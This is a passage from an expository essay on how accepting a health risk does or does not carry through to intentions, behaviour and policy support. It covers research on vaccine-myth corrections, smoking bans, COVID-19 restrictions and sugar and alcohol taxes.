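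The review included only experiments that had succeeded in making people feel more at risk. That is right for studying carry-through, which is about what happens once the premise has changed, but it overstates what an ordinary warning achieves. For vaccination, the average effects in these experiments were 0.38 on intention and 0.33 on behaviour. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal* (Parsons, Newby and French, 2018) also included experiments that had failed to raise risk appraisal, and found that messages about vaccination raised it by only 0.16 standard deviations. The effect on intention was 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.35, so the rise in risk appraisal may have carried through almost completely or not at all.

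Some warnings fail because people accept the danger in general but don't think it applies to them. *Increasing the perceived relevance of cervical screening in older women* describes an experiment on women who didn't plan to go for screening. Some read only about what causes cervical cancer, while others also saw a timeline of how long the disease can take to develop after an infection. Among those who saw the timeline, 24 percent raised their estimate of their own risk, compared with 9 percent of those who didn't. Intention to attend became stronger in 25 percent and 13 percent respectively, though most of the women didn't change their plans. The timeline showed any woman who had assumed that an infection from decades ago no longer mattered that it could still lead to cancer.

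### A danger with no way out

The psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed *protection motivation theory* in 1975 and revised it in 1983. According to the theory, a person facing a danger makes two judgments:

- *Threat appraisal* is how severe the danger is and how vulnerable the person is to it, minus whatever they enjoy about carrying on as before.
- *Coping appraisal* is how well the recommended action works and how confident the person is of managing it, minus what it costs them.

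People protect themselves when the threat seems high and they feel able to cope with it. If the threat seems high but they feel unable to cope, they can still reduce their fear by denying the danger or refusing to think about it. For example, a smoker who has tried to quit six times may be frightened by a photograph of a diseased lung but see nothing useful to do about it. Remembering a grandfather who smoked until he was 90 may be more comforting. This resembles solution aversion, except that the smoker may like the remedy but feel unable to carry it out.

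The larger effects in the second row of the table fit the theory's claim that people need a workable response. So does a survey on obesity, *The Influence of Antiobesity Media Content on Intention to Eat Healthily*, in which coping appraisal accounted for 32 percent of the differences in people's intention to exercise and threat appraisal accounted for about 6 percent. The survey results are correlations, though, and people who already exercise will feel confident that they can.

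The evidence for denial is weaker. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 papers on messages designed to frighten people. The messages worked better when they also told people they could protect themselves, but the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired on average.

One exception comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2020 Jesper Akesson and colleagues gave some of 3,610 people in the United States and Britain either a high or a low expert estimate of how infectious the virus was. People who believed the virus was more infectious were less willing to keep their distance from others, which the researchers called fatalism.

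People can be fatalistic about a risk without denying it. Suppose you think precautions would cut your chance of catching a moderately infectious virus from 50 to 20 percent. If you then learn that the virus is extremely infectious, you may think they would only cut it from 95 to 85 percent. The danger has grown, but the benefit of precautions has fallen from 30 percentage points to 10. A message meant to convince people of the danger has then weakened their reason to take precautions, and a consistent person would become less careful.

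### From intending to doing

Even people who decide to act often fail to do so. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) describes three meta-analyses of experiments that changed people's intentions and then checked what they did. The largest is by Webb and Sheeran (2006). Rhodes and Dickau (2012) covered exercise, and McDermott and colleagues (2016) covered exercise and healthy eating.

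| Meta-analysis | Experiments | Change in intention (d) | Change in behaviour (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran | 47 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 25 | 0.64 | 0.41 |

In Webb and Sheeran's figures, behaviour changed a little over half as much as intention, but some of that change didn't come from intention. They also found 15 experiments that had failed to change intentions (*d* = 0.07), and behaviour in these still changed by 0.20. Compared with these 15, the experiments that did change intentions changed them by 0.59 more and changed behaviour by 0.16 more, about a quarter as much. This estimate is rough because the two sets differed in other ways, but it suggests that "about half" is too high.

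Sheeran and Webb point out in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that correlations can't show how large the gap between intentions and behaviour is. Conner and Norman report a correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behaviour across 465 studies, and some of that must reflect people who intend to carry on doing what they already do.

Intentions that stay the same over time predict behaviour much better than ones that waver. In one study, the correlation was 0.60 for stable intentions and 0.27 for unstable ones. People are less likely to act on their intentions when the goal is difficult or conflicts with another goal. The link between intention and behaviour also tends to be weaker among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same goal is harder for someone with less money and time. Experiments that changed attitudes had more effect on behaviour when people were asked to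 do more of something than when they were asked to do less.

The gap between intention and behaviour makes long-term sacrifices harder to promote. The students who bought condoms after recalling their own lapses could do so within minutes, before their intentions had time to waver, whereas a smoker who is trying to quit has to refuse cigarettes many times a day. Voting for a smoking ban is also a single act, so the gap is probably a smaller obstacle to a ban than to quitting.

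### A correction that seemed to backfire

In the research so far, worry and behaviour moved in the same direction. *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014), the best-known study of vaccine messages, found a less expected pattern. It surveyed 1,759 American parents about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, which a discredited study had claimed causes autism.

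The parents first answered questions about vaccines in general. About twelve days later, the researchers randomly assigned them to read or see one of five things:

1. evidence from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, that the vaccine doesn't cause autism
2. a description of the three diseases
3. a mother's story about her baby's stay in hospital with measles
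4. pictures of children with the diseases
5. a text about feeding birds, for the control group.

The correction reduced the belief it addressed. Among the third of parents with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines, an estimated 8.9 percent of the control group strongly agreed that some vaccines cause autism, compared with 5.1 percent of those who read the correction. But the share of these parents who said they would be very likely to give a future child the vaccine was also lower after the correction, at 45 percent compared with 70 percent in the control group. This intention did not fall among parents with more favourable attitudes.

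The other messages didn't help either. The mother's story made parents more likely to expect serious side effects, and the pictures made them more likely to believe that vaccines cause autism.

Nyhan and colleagues suggest that the sceptical parents defended their attitude by replacing the objection they had lost with other objections to vaccines, which would be a form of motivated reasoning. The researchers had predicted that these parents would become less willing to vaccinate, which makes the result more credible than an unexpected one. However, they had also predicted that the correction would strengthen the false belief, and it weakened it instead.

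The change in belief can't explain why intent fell, because a parent who becomes less afraid of autism has gained a reason to vaccinate. Something else about the text must have put parents off, or the fall was partly chance. If the five groups were equal in size, each had only about 117 of the least favourable parents. These parents' average attitude to vaccination was at the neutral midpoint of the scale, so they weren't committed opponents.

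### Attempts to find the effect again

Several researchers have since looked for the same reversal, and it has mostly failed to appear.

| Study | Who took part | Effect of the correction on false beliefs | Effect on willingness to vaccinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horne and colleagues | 315 American adults | Slight fall | No clear change in general attitudes to vaccines |
| Reavis and colleagues | 585 American parents | No change on autism, slight fall on side effects | No clear change |
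| Haglin | Americans asked about the flu vaccine | Didn't reproduce the original results | No backfire |
| Ecker and colleagues | 380 British adults | Fall | No clear change |
| Morgan and colleagues | 892 Americans worried about vaccine safety | Not the main outcome | One message strengthened booster intentions, none weakened them |

Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues (2017), in *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents*, came closest to a direct replication, because they used the original correction and text about birds. Parents who read the correction without an exercise about their personal values rated their intent to vaccinate at 5.12 out of 6, compared with 5.05 for those who read about birds. But only 38 of the parents had clearly negative attitudes to vaccines, spread over four groups. Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*,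 tested a later version of the finding, from a study in which Nyhan and Reifler corrected the belief that the flu vaccine can give people flu.

Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated a 2017 experiment in which a list of vaccine myths and facts had apparently made people more hesitant. This time the list reduced concern about side effects and belief in a link with autism, with no sign of a backfire even among the most hesitant third. Immediately afterwards, 5 percent of those who had read the list were more concerned about vaccines than at the start, compared with 20 percent of the control group, who had read about avoiding medical errors. People's answers vary when they take a survey twice, so a few people becoming more concerned doesn't show that the list backfired.

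Morgan, Kornides and colleagues (2025), in *Different vaccination debunking interventions*, recruited people with concerns about the COVID-19 vaccines. According to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccine myth-busting can work, study suggests*, stating a myth and then the fact strengthened booster intentions among people who had already completed their first course of vaccination. No message changed the intentions of those who hadn't. In this group, 65 percent had no intention of getting a dose in the next year, so the group's intentions had little room to fall.

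These studies are too small to rule out a modest backfire among determined sceptics, but the original drop of 25 percentage points now looks like an overestimate, and quite possibly a fluke. The other half of the original result has held up better, since corrections fairly often weaken false beliefs about vaccines without making people more willing to vaccinate.

In *Countering antivaccination attitudes* (Horne, Powell and colleagues, 2015), belief that vaccines cause autism had a correlation of −0.70 with favourable attitudes to vaccines, which is very strong static constraint. Yet a correction that slightly reduced the belief had almost no effect on the attitudes (*d* = 0.05). The attitude may have produced the belief, as with high guesses about immigration. The change in the belief may also have been too small to produce a visible change in attitudes.

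Horne and colleagues had more success with a different premise, that the diseases are dangerous. They combined a mother's story, pictures of sick children and short warnings. This improved attitudes to vaccines (*d* = 0.41), most of all among the least favourable third of participants. Campaigners shouldn't rely on this result yet, because similar stories and pictures didn't help in the 2014 study, and a frightening message about the same diseases had no clear effect in Ecker's.

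### Adding a fear and removing one

The CDC's web page on vaccines and autism used to correct the myth of a link between them. In November 2025, under pressure from the Trump administration, the agency changed the page to say that studies haven't ruled out a link. Robert Böhm and colleagues randomly assigned 2,989 American adults to read the old version, the new one or neither. An announcement from the German research institute BNITM, *Communication from the US health authority CDC undermines trust in vaccinations*, reports that people who read the new version thought side effects more likely, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the agency less. CIDRAP's *Words matter* adds that the effect was similar whatever people's politics.

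Parents could be consistent when adding a fear reduces their willingness to vaccinate but removing one doesn't increase it. A sceptical parent may have several reasons to refuse, such as distrust of drug companies and a belief that measles is mild, and rebutting one leaves the others. A parent who had no doubts may need only one new fear to hesitate. The new page also accuses health authorities of ignoring evidence, so it may have reduced trust in vaccines directly, without anyone reasoning from a supposed link to autism. Experiments on health misinformation generally find small effects on intentions, according to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association.

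Many parents who lean towards the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism vaccinate their children anyway. The health research organisation KFF polled American adults in May 2026, and HealthDay's *New KFF poll reveals who is most likely to endorse vaccine myths* gives the results for parents. Among those who keep their children up to date with recommended vaccines, 30 percent thought it definitely or probably true that the MMR vaccine has been proven to cause autism, compared with 57 percent of those who delay or skip vaccines. If the parents in that 30 percent are sure of the claim, they are accepting what they see as a serious risk of autism. More likely they are unsure, or they trust their doctor more than their own hunch. Some may also vaccinate because schools require it.

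### Tobacco: which came first, approval or the law?

Smoking is a good case for tracking whether people act on a risk they accept, because pollsters have asked about it for decades. In Gallup polls, 44 percent of Americans believed that smoking causes cancer in 1958, and 78 percent did in 1968. Between those polls, the US Surgeon General published a report on the evidence. Smoking fell slowly, from about 42 percent of adults in 1965 to about 11 percent in 2023. Taxes and restrictions contributed to that fall, so we can't credit all of it to people acting on what they had learned.

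Evidence about second-hand smoke supplied a reason to stop people from smoking in restaurants, which the danger to smokers doesn't provide by itself. The public accepted the danger to non-smokers surprisingly early. In 1978 the Roper polling organisation told the tobacco industry that nearly six in ten Americans thought smoking was hazardous to non-smokers. The first influential studies of lung cancer in smokers' wives didn't come out until 1981, and the Surgeon General's report on second-hand smoke followed in 1986.

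Even so, in 1987 only 17 percent of Americans told Gallup that restaurants should ban smoking completely. Most of the rest wanted separate smoking areas, which was consistent if they thought those areas would keep the smoke away. Similarly, someone who expects a painless measure to solve climate change has less reason to want a carbon tax. By 2005, a small majority supported a complete smoking ban in restaurants.

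Approval of a smoking ban in all public places rose later and faster, from 39 percent in 2001 to 59 percent in 2011. Slightly more than half of Americans called second-hand smoke very harmful at both ends of that decade, so growing acceptance of the premise doesn't seem to explain the rise. The fall in smoking can't be the main reason either. The share of adults who smoked fell by about four percentage points, so even if every smoker had opposed the ban and every non-smoker had supported it, this would explain only about four of the 20 points.

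The laws had changed much more. No state banned smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars at the end of 2000, but 25 did by the end of 2010. People may have come to approve of the bans as they got used to them. But states where support was growing were presumably also more likely to pass bans, so the national figures can't show whether the laws increased support or growing support led to the laws.

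Ireland is a better test. It banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs, in March 2004, when the United Kingdom had no such law. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues interviewed smokers in both countries before the Irish ban and again about nine months after it began. These are the percentages of Irish smokers who supported a total ban in each place:

| Place | Before the law (%) | After the law (%) |
|---|---|---|
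| Workplaces | 43 | 67 |
| Restaurants | 45 | 77 |
| Pubs | 13 | 46 |

Support grew much less in the United Kingdom. Because the researchers followed the same people and had a comparison country, this is decent evidence that the law changed opinion, though the ban was not randomly assigned and other events in Ireland may have contributed. Within a year, smokers had learned what a smoke-free pub was like, much as Stockholm's drivers learned what a congestion charge was like. They are unlikely to have learned enough about second-hand smoke in that time to explain the change.

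With tobacco, some people who believed that smoking harms others gradually came to accept restrictions, and this helped build enough support for the first bans. Once the bans were in force, many people who had opposed them changed their minds as a result. The governments that went first also didn't need to convince smokers, because most voters didn't smoke.

### COVID-19: worry and restrictions

When COVID-19 began to spread, people had to decide within a few weeks how to act and what the government should do, and anyone who took a risk could endanger others as well as themselves. Marcella Alsan and colleagues surveyed several hundred thousand people in 15 countries about their willingness to give up civil liberties to protect public health. People more exposed to health risks were more willing, and poorer people were less willing.

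Overall willingness declined as the pandemic went on and then levelled off, while the correlation between worry and willingness stayed about the same. People may have become less afraid and changed their minds about restrictions accordingly, which would be carry-through. Or they may have stayed worried but grown tired of restrictions, with worried people remaining more willing than others. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help to distinguish these explanations, since it would show whether the people whose fear fell were the ones whose support fell. It couldn't rule out that something else, such as news of a vaccine, changed both fear and support.

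Alsan and colleagues also ran experiments in which they gave information to randomly chosen people, and this changed how willing those people were to give up liberties for health. Because the people were chosen at random, the change can be attributed to the information. As with the messages about terrorism, it's harder to tell which belief was responsible.

The economist Katrin Schmelz separated the two implications more directly. Near the end of Germany's first lockdown in 2020, she asked 4,799 people how far they would agree to various measures if the government left them voluntary and if it enforced them. Many were more willing to get vaccinated or use a contact-tracing app if it was voluntary, but few responded this way about masks. People who trusted the government were less likely to be more willing when a measure was voluntary.

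Someone who would take a vaccine but resents being forced to accepts that the virus is dangerous and that the vaccine works, but objects to the further premise that the state should compel people. More frightening news about the virus wouldn't necessarily address that objection.

### Taxing sugar and alcohol

A person who accepts that sugary drinks cause diabetes can still say that what other people drink is their own business, because sugary drinks have no equivalent of second-hand smoke. In an experiment published in 2019, James Reynolds and colleagues asked 7,058 adults in England about policies such as taxes and warning labels, randomly varying whether the policy targeted tobacco, alcohol or high-calorie snacks. Seventy-three percent found the policies acceptable for tobacco, 55 percent for alcohol and 54 percent for snacks. Harm to others may explain part of the difference, but people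 are also used to restrictions on tobacco, and fewer of them smoke than drink alcohol or eat snacks.

The researchers also told some people that the policy works, which raised acceptability from 60 to 63 percent. Adding a figure for how well it works brought acceptability to 65 percent, but this further increase was small enough to be due to chance.

A 2020 review by Reynolds and colleagues found much the same across health, the environment and other subjects. They pooled randomised experiments that gave people evidence about whether a policy works and then measured support for it:

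| Evidence given | Participants | Effect on support (standard deviations) | Equivalent change from 50 percent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy works | 30,858 | +0.11 | To 54 percent |
| The policy doesn't work | 5,078 | −0.14 | To 44 percent |

These experiments changed a linking premise but not the information about how serious the problem was. The effects on support were small but reliable, and larger than the effect of the climate consensus message on support for action. The experiments also show that people consider a policy's effectiveness, so their support isn't just an expression of party loyalty or concern. But a four-point increase in support won't overcome opposition to a tax that most people think is unfair. The participants also didn't have to pay any of the taxes they were asked about.

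Actual taxes on drinks have had mixed success. In Berkeley, California, 76 percent of voters approved one in 2014. Cook County, which includes Chicago, began charging a cent an ounce in August 2017, but its board voted to repeal the tax about two months later, after an expensive campaign by the drinks industry and many complaints from shoppers. In Britain, a survey of 3,104 adults in late 2017 found that 70 percent supported a levy on sugary drinks due to start the next April. As with carbon taxes, people seem to prefer a tax that somebody else appears to pay. The British levy falls on manufacturers, many of whom avoided it by using less sugar, while shoppers in Cook County saw the tax on their receipts.

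Drinking is harder to treat as a private matter, because it leads to accidents and violence, but far fewer people know that it causes cancer. In 2017 government liquor stores in Whitehorse, in northern Canada, put cancer warnings on bottles, then stopped after about a month when the industry objected. Researchers who surveyed customers before and afterwards found that those who had learned about the cancer risk were more likely to support higher alcohol prices. This is stronger evidence than a single survey, but people who noticed and remembered the warning may already have been more open to such policies.

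The share of Americans who told Gallup that even moderate drinking is bad for health rose from 28 percent in 2018 to 53 percent in 2025. The share who drink fell from 62 percent in 2023 to 54 percent in 2025, the lowest in nearly 90 years of polling. People may be drinking less because they believe alcohol is harmful, or they may find that easier to believe after giving up alcohol for other reasons. If the decline continues, a higher alcohol tax would fall on fewer voters and could be easier to pass, even if nobody became more worried about drinking.
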